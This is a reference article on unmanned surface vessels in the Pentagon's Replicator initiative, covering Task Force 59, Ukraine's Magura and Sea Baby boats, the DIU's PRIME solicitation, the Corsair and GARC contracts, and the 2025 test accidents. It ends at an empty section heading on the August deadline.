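# Unmanned Surface Vessels in the Pentagon's Replicator Initiative

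## The precedents in the Persian Gulf and the Black Sea

An unmanned surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship with no crew aboard. USVs range from slow sailing craft that carry cameras for months at a time to speedboats packed with explosives and ships big enough to carry shipping containers. Small USVs, about the size of a speedboat, became more important in American defence planning in August 2023, when the Pentagon launched Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, ran the initiative. The US Navy had already been operating crewless boats from Bahrain since 2021, mainly to watch shipping, and Ukraine had been using them to attack Russian warships since 2022.

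A USV can be controlled in several ways. Under remote control, a person steers it over a radio or satellite link, and the boat is only as dependable as that link. With autonomous navigation, the operator sets a route or destination and onboard software does the steering. With collaborative autonomy, software lets several vehicles coordinate their movements on a shared task, so one person can direct the group. The military usually calls such a group a swarm, and the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cautions that swarming would probably need further advances in artificial intelligence or networked communications. Many boats mix these modes. The decision to fire is separate from the mode of control, so someone ashore can still make it even when a boat navigates itself to a patrol area.

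The Pentagon described Replicator's systems as "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders accept a higher risk of losing them. An attritable patrol boat may still return from many missions, while a vehicle used in a one-way attack destroys itself on its target.

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the initiative on 28 August 2023. Eight days later she gave its goal as fielding unmanned systems "at a scale of multiple thousands" within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023). The figure covered aircraft, ground vehicles and spacecraft as well as boats. The initiative was meant to counter China's advantage in mass, which Hicks defined as more ships, missiles and forces. Many cheap systems would spread American combat power over more targets, and an opponent might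 have to use a costly interceptor on each one. Hicks did not ask for new money for fiscal 2024 and intended to speed up production with the department's existing funds and authorities.

### Task Force 59, September 2021 to January 2024

Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US Naval Forces Central Command (NAVCENT) and its Fifth Fleet, set up Task Force 59 in Bahrain on 9 September 2021. He wanted it to improve the Navy's picture of activity at sea and strengthen deterrence (Franklin, 2021, *U.S. 5th Fleet Launches New Task Force to Integrate Unmanned Systems*). The task force had a staff of roughly 20, and the fleet's area covers nearly 2.5 million square miles of water.

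The Navy leased the task force's boats from industry instead of buying a fleet, and kept control of their missions, Military Times (2022) reported. One of the main boats was the Saildrone Explorer, a 23-foot craft that moves by wind and runs its sensors on solar power. Reuters explained in May 2024 that its Californian maker, Saildrone, operates and maintains its own vessels and charges customers for the data, which lets the Navy pay out of operating expenses and avoid the slower procurement budget. The task force also had the Devil Ray T38, a fast boat from the Florida firm MARTAC.

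The boats sent their data to a control centre ashore, where software alerted human operators to vessels that departed from normal traffic patterns. Cooper said in October 2022 that about 8,000 ships were under way in the Gulf, far too many for a person to pick out the unusual ones. He called the software "pretty accurate", but this was a commander's impression, not a measured error rate.

Much of the technical work went into keeping the boats connected. The task force built a mesh network, in which each node relays data to the next, for use where normal communications fail. It tested the network at sea with Saudi Arabia, improved it, and tested it again a week later with Jordan, then with Israel, and then with NATO allies off Portugal. At first the network worked only within line of sight. During Digital Horizon, a three-week event in late 2022, the task force put a relay on a small drone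 aircraft flown from a Coast Guard cutter, which extended the network's range over the horizon. In The War Zone's *Navy’s Task Force 59 To Keep Tabs On Iran*, Commander Timothy Hawkins, a Fifth Fleet spokesman, also described progress towards letting one operator command several systems from one screen.

Expanding the fleet was harder. In March 2022 Cooper set a goal of 100 USVs patrolling Middle Eastern waters by the summer of 2023, with partner countries making most of the investment, Seapower (2022) reported. The United States would supply 20 and its partners 80. The Navy had its 20 by January 2023. In February, NAVCENT's *U.S., Bahrain Establish Working Group to Operationalize Unmanned Fleet* (2023) described participating nations as "nearing the halfway point". In October, after the deadline, another Fifth Fleet spokesman said in a newspaper article republished by Zawya that the effort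 was "about halfway there". So the total had barely grown in eight months, and most of the shortfall was in the partners' share.

In 2022 Iranian ships twice took American unmanned boats, a risk no exercise had tested. On the night of 29 August, a Revolutionary Guards support ship took a Saildrone Explorer in tow in the Gulf and released it after about four hours, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). Two days later the Iranian frigate Jamaran lifted two more out of the Red Sea. Two American destroyers and their helicopters closed in, and the frigate released both boats the next morning, according to NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022). The cameras were missing, and Al-Monitor (2022) reported that it was unclear whether the Iranians had taken them or they had come loose on deck. Iranian media said the boats had been a hazard in shipping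 lanes, but the Navy said they were at least four nautical miles from the nearest lane. The slow, unarmed boats could not resist capture, and the Navy needed crewed warships to recover the two in the Red Sea.

On 23 October 2023, in an exercise called Digital Talon, the US Navy's Task Force 59 used crewed and uncrewed vessels to find a target boat. A Devil Ray, an uncrewed boat, then hit the target with small missiles on every attempt. NAVCENT's *Exercise Digital Talon Advances Unmanned Lethality at Sea* (2023) records that a human operator in Bahrain made each decision to engage. On 3 January 2024 the Navy created Task Group 59.1 to focus on operational deployments that team sailors with uncrewed systems. By then Task Force 59 had tried more than 23 different systems.

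All this gave the Navy good evidence on surveillance, data relay, quick repair cycles with manufacturers, and endurance (one type of boat stayed out for more than 200 days without refuelling or maintenance). It gave almost none on the kind of war Replicator was meant for. When The War Zone asked in January 2023 about large swarms like those that studies recommend for the Taiwan Strait, Hawkins answered "we'll see" and returned to the subject of surveillance. The boats numbered in the tens and had fired only at practice targets, and no opponent had tried to sink large numbers of them. Two Navy sources told Reuters in 2024 that too few sailors could pilot the drones or analyse what they sent back. Task Force 59 did not operate drone boats in a real war until 2026, against Iran.

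### Ukraine's naval drones

Ukraine turned to the same kind of craft out of need. It had no fleet that could face Russia's, and although its missiles sank the cruiser Moskva in 2022, it lacked a cheap weapon it could keep using at sea. The most detailed account of what followed is *The Black Sea Blueprint for Taiwan*, a 2026 study by Semenchenko, Carpenter and colleagues for the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence centre. The study draws on interviews with the operators and manufacturers, which make it detailed but also somewhat favourable to its subject. Many of the results below rest on announcements by Ukraine's own services.

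Ukraine relied mainly on two families of boat, the Magura and the Sea Baby. The Magura began in May 2022, when engineers from the SBU, Ukraine's security service, fitted a fishing boat with a Starlink satellite internet terminal. Military intelligence, the GUR, later took over its development. The V5, the version that sank ships in 2024, has a 5.5-metre carbon-fibre hull that is hard to detect on radar, a range of about 800 kilometres and a warhead of 200 to 320 kilograms. The SBU's Sea Baby is slightly longer and carries up to about 850 kilograms.

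In a typical attack, operators use a satellite link to guide a group of boats towards a ship or harbour at night. Near the target the group may split, so that some boats draw the ship's fire while others run at the hull, or so that each part attacks a different ship. The boats explode on contact, and one or two hits are often enough to disable a warship. Semenchenko and colleagues estimate that in successful operations Ukraine accepted the loss of roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the boats it sent.

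Ukraine learned most of this method from failed attacks. The first combat sortie of the Magura V3, in autumn 2022, failed when the boats lost their Starlink connection. None reached a target, and only two of five came back. Later versions carried a backup satellite antenna. On 29 October 2022 seven V3s entered the harbour of Sevastopol, the main Russian naval base in Crimea, and damaged the frigate Admiral Makarov and a minesweeper in the first successful naval drone strike there. But in May 2023 three V5s attacked the reconnaissance ship Ivan Khurs without seriously damaging it, and an attack on the Priazovye failed in June. Ukraine then switched from small daytime attacks to larger groups of boats at night.

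On 1 February 2024, ten Magura unmanned boats attacked the missile corvette Ivanovets. Four drew its fire while the other six got through and sank it. Two weeks later, another ten attacked the landing ship Caesar Kunikov. Russia claimed to have destroyed four of them, and the rest sank the ship. Maguras sank the patrol ship Sergey Kotov on 5 March. In a later attack that year on four vessels, Russian defences destroyed seven boats, but at least four others hit their targets.

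Reuters reported in August 2025 that Ukraine's drone boats cost close to $250,000 each. Ukraine's defence ministry valued the Ivanovets at $60 million to $70 million, so the ten boats sent against it cost about 4 per cent of its value. That figure leaves out the failed raids, the satellite service and the intelligence needed to find the target, but no plausible estimate of these would raise the total above the ship's value.

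Russia's larger response was to relocate much of the Black Sea Fleet from Crimea, which gCaptain (2026) attributes to attacks by explosive boats. The boats were not the only cause. Missile strikes and the loss of Snake Island had already pushed Russian surface ships out of the north-western Black Sea, and coastal missiles remained a threat throughout. The boats added sustained pressure because Ukraine could send another group a few weeks after an attack.

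After the Sevastopol raid, Russia closed harbours to drone boats with booms and anti-torpedo nets. From late 2023 its most effective counter was the helicopter, whose crews hunted the boats in open water with thermal imagers. Ukraine answered by mounting R-73 air-to-air missiles on Maguras. By Ukraine's account, these shot down two Mi-8 helicopters on 31 December 2024, and a larger model armed with American Sidewinder missiles shot down two Su-30 jets on 2 May 2025. In September 2025 Sea Babies attacked the ports of Tuapse and Novorossiysk with small drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. That December an underwater version reportedly struck a Russian submarine. Semenchenko and colleagues count a new variant about every six months. The United States had also adopted the one-way attack by July 2026, when three of its drone boats hit an Iranian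 naval base.

### How far the precedent reaches towards Taiwan

Pentagon officials have said that Replicator draws on the war in Ukraine. The war they were preparing for would be different, and admirers of Ukraine's campaign disagree about how much of its approach would work in that war.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, advises the Navy on autonomous craft and sees a model to copy. He told Reuters in 2024 that swarms of small boats could shield aircraft carriers and obstruct Chinese troop ships, and that the Navy should field armed ones "right away". International Policy Digest's *Ukraine’s Naval War Offers a Stark Warning for the U.S. Navy* also applies the lesson well beyond the Black Sea. Semenchenko and colleagues explain how such boats could disrupt an invasion. An invasion fleet has to cross on schedule, arrive on the right tide and unload close to shore,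 and it has far less room to manoeuvre in the last 20 to 30 kilometres. Boats that hit only a few transports, or merely make them dodge, could still upset the timetable. The aim would be to delay the fleet, and Semenchenko and colleagues do not expect drones to destroy China's navy.

Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, the Navy's director of surface warfare, took a narrower view before a Senate subcommittee in April 2026. He praised the Ukrainians for adapting faster than their enemy and for exercising "sea control without a navy". But he said they had been able to focus because theirs was a "localized problem" in a "limited theater", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026). He added that Russia could have reacted earlier. Ukraine's success therefore depended partly on Russia's slow reaction, and American planners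 cannot count on China reacting as slowly.

Distance matters less for Taiwan than for the United States. The strait is 130 to 180 kilometres wide at its narrowest, well within a Magura's range, so boats launched from Taiwan's coast could reach an invasion fleet. American boats would have to be in place beforehand or cross far more water. Developments Today's *Ukraine’s success is a lesson, not a blueprint* reports the objection that they might be observed for most of such a crossing. The Congressional Research Service also lists range and bad weather among the open questions about Replicator's systems in the Pacific.

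Waves in the strait are higher than in the Black Sea for much of the year, with monsoon winds and strong currents. Semenchenko and colleagues argue that such conditions can help the boats, because a wake is visible for dozens of kilometres on smooth water but is hidden by rough seas and poor visibility. This is reasonable as a point about detection, but they also assume that a hull of five or six metres can keep its speed, course and satellite link in the same seas. The Black Sea campaign did not test that in conditions as harsh as the strait's.

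Jamming is a more serious difficulty. Ukraine lost its first V3 sortie when a commercial satellite service dropped out, but it then had months to fit a backup. Taiwan would face heavy electronic warfare from the first day, probably with no resupply for a month, and could not redesign its boats between attacks. One recommendation is to stockpile thousands of boats of varied types before a war, compared with the ten or so used in Ukraine's best-known attacks, and to give them pre-programmed missions for when the link fails.

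Ukraine's boats are mainly remote-controlled, and Reuters credited their success in one-way attacks to that simplicity and their price. But if every boat needs its own operator, a force of thousands needs thousands of trained people and as many working control links. The Pentagon wanted boats that could move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each, several times the Ukrainian price. The case for paying more depends on the boats being able to coordinate autonomously under fire, which neither Task Force 59 nor Ukraine had tested when the DIU issued PRIME, its solicitation for small USVs, in January 2024.

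## What Replicator asked boatbuilders for, 2023 to 2024

The DIU published PRIME, short for Production-Ready, Inexpensive, Maritime Expeditionary, at the end of January 2024, five months after Hicks announced Replicator. The DIU wanted two products: a small USV that could intercept another vessel, and software that would let a group of these boats hunt together. The full text, available in sUAS News' *Production-Ready, Inexpensive, Maritime Expeditionary (PRIME) Small Unmanned Surface Vehicle (sUSV)*, does not mention Replicator, but a DIU spokeswoman confirmed the connection to reporters that week, according to Breaking Defense's *Replicator’s ‘PRIME’ time*.

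The DIU said the Navy needed interceptors that could cross hundreds of miles of contested water on their own, wait in an assigned area while watching for threats, and then sprint to "interdict a noncooperative, maneuvering vessel". Companies had to offer a complete boat with its own autonomy, not just a hull or a retrofit kit. The DIU encouraged established boatbuilders to team up with makers of sensors and software. It left the dimensions open and asked for "inexpensive" boats without setting a price, as The War Zone's *Drone Boat Swarm Vision Laid Out By DoD* pointed out.

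### The requirements for the boat

The DIU put production rate first, requiring each company to be ready to build at least 10 boats a month, or 120 a year, from spring 2025. It called this "of essential importance" and asked about factories, workforce, and suppliers of hulls, engines, sensors and computers. A company that began in April 2025 at the minimum rate would have finished about 50 boats by the end of August, Replicator's deadline. Unless they built much faster than the DIU required, several such companies together would have supplied only a small part of the thousands of drones Replicator was meant to field.

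The boat had to run on diesel and carry 1,000 pounds for 500 to 1,000 nautical miles in moderate seas. Even 500 nautical miles exceeds the range of Ukraine's Magura V5, and the payload is about 40 per cent heavier than the V5's largest warhead. The War Zone, which also drew on the DIU's answers to companies' questions, counted fuel as part of the 1,000 pounds, but the solicitation does not. Fuel for such a voyage could take up much of that weight.

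After arriving, the boat had to loiter for several days and keep enough fuel to return. That would let boats take up position near a strait before an invasion began. The DIU also wanted a sprint speed of at least 35 knots in calm water, which is faster than most large warships.

The boat had to be able to avoid collisions in poor visibility, and to follow a ship through crowded shipping lanes or intercept one trying to escape there, all without satellite navigation such as GPS. It also had to continue its mission safely if it lost contact with its control station. The DIU let the companies decide how to meet these requirements.

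The DIU then ranked its further wishes in two tiers. The upper tier included a small drone aircraft to help find ships, resistance to jamming, and the ability to limit radio and radar emissions automatically near particular vessels. The lower tier included storage in a shipping container, ease of export to allies, room for interchangeable sensors and "effectors" (a military term for weapons and electronic warfare equipment), and automatic recognition of a ship from its hull shape, masts or painted markings. The low rank of automatic ship recognition suggests that the DIU expected a person, or some other sensor, to identify the target in the first boats.

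### Why the coordination software was separate

The DIU planned to evaluate boats and coordination software separately and then recommend which to pair. A firm that made only the software had to apply without a boatbuilder as partner. A boatbuilder with its own coordination software could offer both together, but every boat had to accept another company's software through open or standard interfaces.

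The DIU did not give its reasons, but one requirement suggests them. The software had to coordinate boats of different makes, with different speeds, sensors and radios. If each builder had supplied its own software, boats from rival companies might not have been able to work in the same group, and the Pentagon would have depended on each builder for improvements. Using separate suppliers made integration harder, because one company's program would send a boat where the group needed it, another's would keep it from hitting anything, and someone had to make the two work together.

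The group's first task was to search for a ship and combine the boats' detections into a single track. The DIU worried about "track splitting", in which one ship appears to the operators as two. During a chase, the boats had to respond together if the target suddenly changed course or speed, or used small craft or bystander vessels to block them. If the group lost boats to damage or malfunction, the rest had to redistribute the work among themselves and carry on without waiting for instructions from shore.

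The War Zone called these demands a "huge leap" over the boats then in use in Ukraine. Companies could support their claims with simulation, analysis or trials on the water, as long as they stated which they had used. The DIU could favor firms that had already put systems into operational use.

### What "interceptor" meant

An interceptor can be a patrol boat that catches up with a suspicious vessel and shadows or stops it, or a weapon that rams its target. Within days of the solicitation, Defense Daily's *DIU Seeks Small, Affordable Exploding USVs For Navy* used the second meaning and described boats that would hunt for targets and explode on contact, although the solicitation mentions no warhead. The War Zone treated explosive boats as one possibility, alongside armed boats, decoys and electronic warfare.

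Better evidence came in April 2026, when Rebecca Gassler, the Navy's acquisition executive for robotic and autonomous systems, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Navy now wanted small USVs with a wider variety of payloads. She said the original ones "were focused solely on one way attack for the most part", but she didn't name PRIME or any specific boat. At the same hearing, Rear Admiral Trinque said the Pentagon had bought small USVs under Replicator and given them to the Navy for experiments and "some operational needs".

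Gassler's account fits the heavy payload, the sprint and the software that lets a group of boats chase a ship. The fuel reserve for a return voyage fits a patrol boat better, but it would also let an explosive boat come home if it found no target. The DIU most likely wanted a boat that could do both jobs, with one-way attack as the Navy's main interest. The public documents do not show how many of the boats it bought were meant to carry explosives.

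An unmanned boat that attacks ships falls under Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with realistic testing and operator training. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

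The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A boat that steers itself into a warship its operator picked out on the boat's camera is therefore semi-autonomous, even if the radio link fails on the way. It would be autonomous if a commander sent it to a patrol area with a group of other boats and let their software choose which ships to hit. With some exceptions, mainly for defensive systems, an autonomous weapon needs approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense, the post Hicks then held, can waive that review for urgent military need.

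PRIME required boats that could intercept a ship without satellite navigation and continue after losing communications, but it did not specify who would authorise an attack. It listed a control interface for a human operator among its lowest-priority requests. The DIU's product catalogue later said PRIME boats were meant to detect, intercept and deter vessels "with minimal human oversight", which could refer to navigation, the choice of target, or both. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed compliance with the directive as an open issue for Congress. Neither the DIU's nor the Navy's public descriptions of the boats mention a review.

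### The selection and the secrecy around it

Hicks announced the first group of Replicator purchases, or "tranche", on 6 May 2024. It included USVs, drone aircraft and defences against drones, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities* (2024). She named only one product, the Switchblade 600, a flying one-way attack weapon. The announcement formally placed PRIME within Replicator, reported more than 100 applications, and disclosed that other maritime systems in the tranche were classified. The Pentagon had secured about $500 million for the whole initiative in fiscal 2024 and requested roughly the same for 2025.

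Maher (2024), in *DIU, Navy award contracts for small sea drones for Replicator*, reported that the DIU announced PRIME's prototype contracts on 12 August. DIU director Doug Beck had said the week before that there were three companies, but the DIU did not name them, according to Defense Daily's *DIU Sheds More Light On Recent sUSV Awards*. It described them only as a mix of mid-size, non-traditional and venture-backed firms. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Replicator Initiative Maritime Domain Contract Awards Announced*, the DIU and the Navy had compared the companies' production capacity and the performance and autonomy of their boats. Lisbeth Perez of the trade site MeriTalk reported that independent assessors would then check each company's production plans for bottlenecks and supply risks.

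PRIME used other transaction agreements (OTAs), which are Pentagon contracts outside the usual procurement rules. If a prototype succeeds, an OTA allows the Pentagon to award a production contract without a new competition. The DIU had told applicants that this second contract could be "significantly larger". The three companies chosen that summer therefore had a path to mass production that their roughly 100 rivals lacked.

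The three vendors of August 2024 were probably Saronic, Textron Systems and MARTAC. The DIU's undated online catalogue lists three boats under PRIME, one from each company: the Corsair (Defense Innovation Unit, *Saronic Technologies, Inc*), the Tsunami (*Textron Systems*) and the T24 Devil Ray (*Maritime Tactical Systems, Inc. (MARTAC)*). The DIU has not confirmed that these were the same three vendors, and it could have added an entry later. *Surface Navy 2025* (Scott and Fabey, 2025) also supports Textron's inclusion, reporting that a Navy programme manager showed a slide on 15 January 2025 with a Tsunami among the PRIME boats. Textron had built the Tsunami family by fitting its autonomy system to standard hulls from the commercial boatbuilder Brunswick, the kind of partnership the DIU had invited.

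On 14 November 2024 Hicks announced a second tranche, which again included maritime systems that the Pentagon kept classified. It also included "integrated enablers", software to coordinate "hundreds or thousands of unmanned assets" and keep them working together under jamming (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous*, 2024). By then the Pentagon had considered more than 500 firms across both tranches and awarded contracts to more than 30.

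The DIU named seven software companies later that month. Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero won contracts under a project called Autonomous Collaborative Teaming (ACT), to coordinate groups of vehicles of different types. ACT had a wider scope than PRIME's coordination software because it covered vehicles in the air as well as at sea. The DIU paused L3Harris's contract in 2025. Viasat, Aalyria, Higher Ground and IoT/AI won contracts under the ORIENT project, to keep the vehicles communicating when some links fail.

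The Pentagon cited operational security as its reason for withholding details about individual systems. Hicks said it would reveal details "at a time and place and manner of our choosing". Events in the Black Sea lend this argument some support, since Russia adapted its harbour defences after seeing Ukraine's boats attack. An opponent that knew the range, sensors and numbers of the American boats could prepare in the same way before a war.

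Some members of Congress complained that they too had trouble finding out what they were paying for, and asked for briefings on the systems and how the military meant to use them. The Congressional Research Service warned that a lack of information, classified or unclassified, could raise doubts about whether the Pentagon had properly analysed Replicator's costs and capabilities. It said Congress could require regular reports or ask its auditors to investigate. Operational security is a weak reason to withhold this information from Congress, because the Pentagon can brief members in classified sessions. It was reportedly arranging briefings. The Pentagon's inspector general opened an inquiry into Replicator in July 2024.

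### The Corsair and the GARC

One of the two boats that dominate public accounts of Replicator at sea is the Corsair, made by Saronic, a start-up in Austin, Texas. Saronic had previously built two smaller boats, the 6-foot Spyglass and the 14-foot Cutlass, according to Axios' *How Saronic slots into the unmanned arms race* (2024). Neither came close to meeting PRIME's requirements. The Cutlass can travel 300 nautical miles with 200 pounds aboard, by Saronic's figures, and its top speed is 20 knots. Saronic unveiled the Corsair in October 2024, two months after the DIU announced the PRIME contracts. Breaking Defense reported that the company planned to build "hundreds" from the following year.

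BlackSea Technologies builds the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) in Baltimore. An operator can steer a GARC from a nearby boat or a remote station, or let it run autonomously. BlackSea formed in 2022 through acquisitions, according to the Maryland Department of Commerce. Cooley's *BlackSea Technologies to Be Acquired by AEVEX for $650 Million* (2026) lists the engineering firm Maritime Applied Physics Corporation as the first. AEVEX, a maker of drones and military software, has since bought BlackSea and made it its maritime division, Ocean News reported in *AEVEX Acquires BlackSea Technologies to Build Multi-Domain Autonomous Systems Force*.

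| | PRIME requirement | Corsair | GARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Not specified | 24 feet | 16 feet |
| Range | 500 to 1,000 nautical miles | 1,000 nautical miles | More than 600 nautical miles |
| Payload | 1,000 pounds | 1,000 pounds | Up to 1,000 pounds |
| Top speed | 35 knots or more | About 35 knots | Up to 40 knots |

The Corsair's figures come from its builder, Saronic. They match the upper end of the DIU's request so closely that the company probably designed the boat around it. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Chief of Naval Operations Adm. Jim Kilby Visits BlackSea Technologies* (2025) gives the GARC's length. SOF News' *Navy Deploys GARC Sea Drone for Autonomous ISR Operations* gives its speed and payload, and cites press reports that it costs roughly $250,000. Its range comes from SOFREP, a military news site, and is the least certain number in the table. It is also unclear whether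 a GARC can cover that distance with a full load, as PRIME required.

The DIU's catalogue lists the Corsair under PRIME, which the Pentagon's May 2024 announcement made part of Replicator. The U.S. Navy's *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV) Family of Systems (FoS)* (2025) describes a prototype called "sUSV Next" that may be the Corsair, but this is an inference because the Navy does not name the maker. That prototype was selected through the DIU's process in July 2024 and passed tests of its seakeeping and single-boat autonomy. The DIU then bought eight more for the ACT project.

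The official link between the GARC and Replicator is weaker. In the same fact file, the Navy traces its first GARCs to a different Pentagon fund, Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies (APFIT), which helps small companies sell new technology to the military. The Navy dates the production contract to July 2024 and does not mention Replicator. The trade press does connect the two. Defense Daily's *BlackSea Unveils its Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel Bid For U.S. Navy*, for example, called the GARC a "Replicator vessel".

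The press's view has some indirect official support. In May 2024 the Pentagon said PRIME was "diversifying the vendor base for USVs", which implies the Pentagon already had at least one supplier. It was also keeping other maritime purchases classified. BlackSea was then building GARCs for the Navy, and by spring 2026 it had produced more than 300, according to Naval News' *New Comet and Chaser USV by BlackSea Technologies*. This makes the GARC a strong candidate for one of the undisclosed purchases.

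## Production contracts, test accidents and the missed target, 2025

### The GARC and Corsair contracts

The Navy was already buying GARCs in quantity when 2025 began. As of January, the Pentagon had committed more than $160 million to the boat, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy ramping up production of autonomous GARC vessels*. Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, who ran the Navy's procurement office for unmanned and small combatant vessels, expected that later in the year BlackSea would be building 32 boats a month. He would not say how many the Navy meant to buy in total.

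In 2022, BlackSea's predecessor had a $2 million Navy contract to start building five GARCs. By October 2025, that contract was worth up to $213 million, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. Company executives said BlackSea was then building 32 boats a month and had about 235 employees in Baltimore, up from 57 before the 2022 takeover.

BlackSea took most of the year to reach that rate. Forecast International's *American USV Builders Anticipate Mass Demand from U.S. Navy* (2025) estimated in February that at least three dozen GARCs existed. In August, The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) put deliveries at more than 100. Both figures are minimums, but they suggest that output in the first half of the year averaged closer to a dozen a month than to 32.

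Saronic's production agreement came later and was larger. Federal procurement records date it to 16 May 2025, with a ceiling above $392 million and an end date of 30 May 2031, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy moves to buy autonomous maritime drones from Saronic via $392M OTA*. In July the Navy awarded nearly $197 million under it. The records describe the purchase only as "small craft". A Navy official confirmed that the records were accurate but would not give quantities, products or delivery dates. Before this agreement, Saronic had mainly done prototype work, including under DIU agreements worth more than $26 million.

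The Navy and Saronic publicised the agreement only in December, when Navy Secretary John Phelan said they had gone "from prototype to production in under a year". The Maritime Executive's *Saronic Secures $392M Unmanned-Vessel Contract From the U.S. Navy* (2025) identified the boat as the Corsair. Phelan's claim holds if the period runs from the DIU's choice of prototypes in July 2024 to the Navy's signing of the production agreement ten months later. It is borderline if the period ends with the first known production award, about a year after the prototypes were chosen. Neither date shows when sailors received boats. The "open competition" that Phelan also credited took place in 2024, under PRIME.

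### The accident of 23 June

On the afternoon of 23 June 2025, support boats were towing GARCs out of Channel Islands Harbor in California to test autonomy software. Some GARCs ran L3Harris's program and others ran Anduril's. Their engines were in neutral and the autonomy software was off, because it was not supposed to take over until the GARCs were well out to sea. The fullest account is in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), which Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes at length.

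One GARC with L3Harris's software switched into autonomous mode anyway. That mode required it to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was tied to a towboat. It sped forward, swerved back and forth across the towboat's path and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. He had no way to take control of the GARC, which then turned back towards the overturned boat. A second captain steered his vessel between them, and a third boat picked up the man in the water. The incident lasted about three minutes, and the rescued captain declined medical attention.

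The GARC probably swerved because of the 80-metre rule, since no manoeuvre could take it that far from a boat it was tied to. The rule does not explain why the GARC turned back, and Manson writes that the reason remains unclear.

The Navy command responsible for the test said at first that the boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". It would not say whether the command came from a person or a malfunction, or confirm that the boat was a GARC, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. Manson reports that a safety investigation later found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that released the safety lock meant to keep the boat out of autonomous mode. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company.

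Engineers then added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats clearly display which mode they were in. Rival companies also agreed to share safety lessons. The fixes point to a design weakness as well as human error. One mistaken message from shore had been enough to unlock a boat under tow, and the man towing it could not easily see the change and had no way to stop it.

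### The July collision and the software fault

A few weeks later, during another Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit it on the starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the crash and published the story on 20 August. The boats came from Saronic and BlackSea, and the videos show the marking GARC-096. The Maritime Executive judged from the boats' appearance that the stalled one was a Corsair and the other a GARC. The moving boat hit a wave just before the impact and seemed to continue on its course afterwards.

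PRIME's basic requirements included avoiding collisions, but no one has publicly explained why the moving boat failed to avoid a stationary one in daylight. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error. The failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the outside autonomy software. When one company's program sends commands to another's, both must always have the same record of which program is in control. The source did not say which failures occurred in which accident.

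The DIU had known this would be hard. When it hired its software companies in November 2024, an official said the vehicles receiving the software "may then require their own hardware fixes" and called the short time for testing a challenge, according to Washington Technology's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024).

More than a dozen drone boats also failed in a Navy exercise off California in May 2025, and sailors warned of safety violations and possible loss of life, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation of Anduril summarised in *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* (Loizos, 2025). Asked by Reuters about its test failures in general, Anduril called them "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and a deliberate part of development. The Journal also reported that a BlackSea boat drifted after its steering failed and that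 target-recognition software on crewless boats failed in drills, according to *Pentagon AI Drone Program Faces Major Setbacks* (DroneXL, 2025).

Aditi Kumar, the DIU's former principal deputy director, defended the accidents at a public discussion on 21 August 2025, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). "They're blowing up some boats", she said, and that was what testing looked like. Her defence is reasonable for the July collision, which did some damage to boats that the Navy had bought to risk. It is weaker for the June accident, which came a month after the sailors' warnings and put a man in the water in front of a boat that no one nearby could switch off.

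### The L3Harris pause and the review of the Navy's office

After the July collision, the DIU indefinitely paused its contract with L3Harris, worth close to $20 million, two people told Reuters. The contract covered the swarm software that L3Harris had been hired to prototype for Replicator (L3Harris, 2024). The DIU declined to comment. Toby Magsig, who runs L3Harris's autonomy business, said the company stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. Manson reports that the boat in the June accident was running L3Harris's software, but no public account identifies whose software the boats in the July collision were running. The pause may therefore have been a response to the June accident, the July collision or the company's wider performance.

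The Pentagon did not answer questions about the causes of the accidents or the pause. A spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach, between operators and industry".

In an April LinkedIn post, the Navy's procurement office praised a demonstration of software controlling BlackSea's boats. Colin Carroll, then chief of staff to Deputy Secretary of Defense Steven Feinberg, replied publicly that the work seemed to duplicate other Pentagon efforts and that he expected "changes in this program's future". In July Feinberg questioned Navy officials about their crewless boats. Three people briefed on the meeting told Reuters that he was unimpressed by some of the boats' capabilities and doubted the boats were worth the money. By August the office was under review and faced restructuring or closure, four people said. The Navy would not discuss the review, but a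 spokesman said the office stood by its mission.

The Navy had already dismissed Smith, the office's head, after its inspector general substantiated a complaint against him. The Maritime Executive dates his removal to May, before either accident. No published account connects the complaint with the boats. In December the Navy moved its robotic and autonomous systems to a new office under Rebecca Gassler.

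### The August deadline

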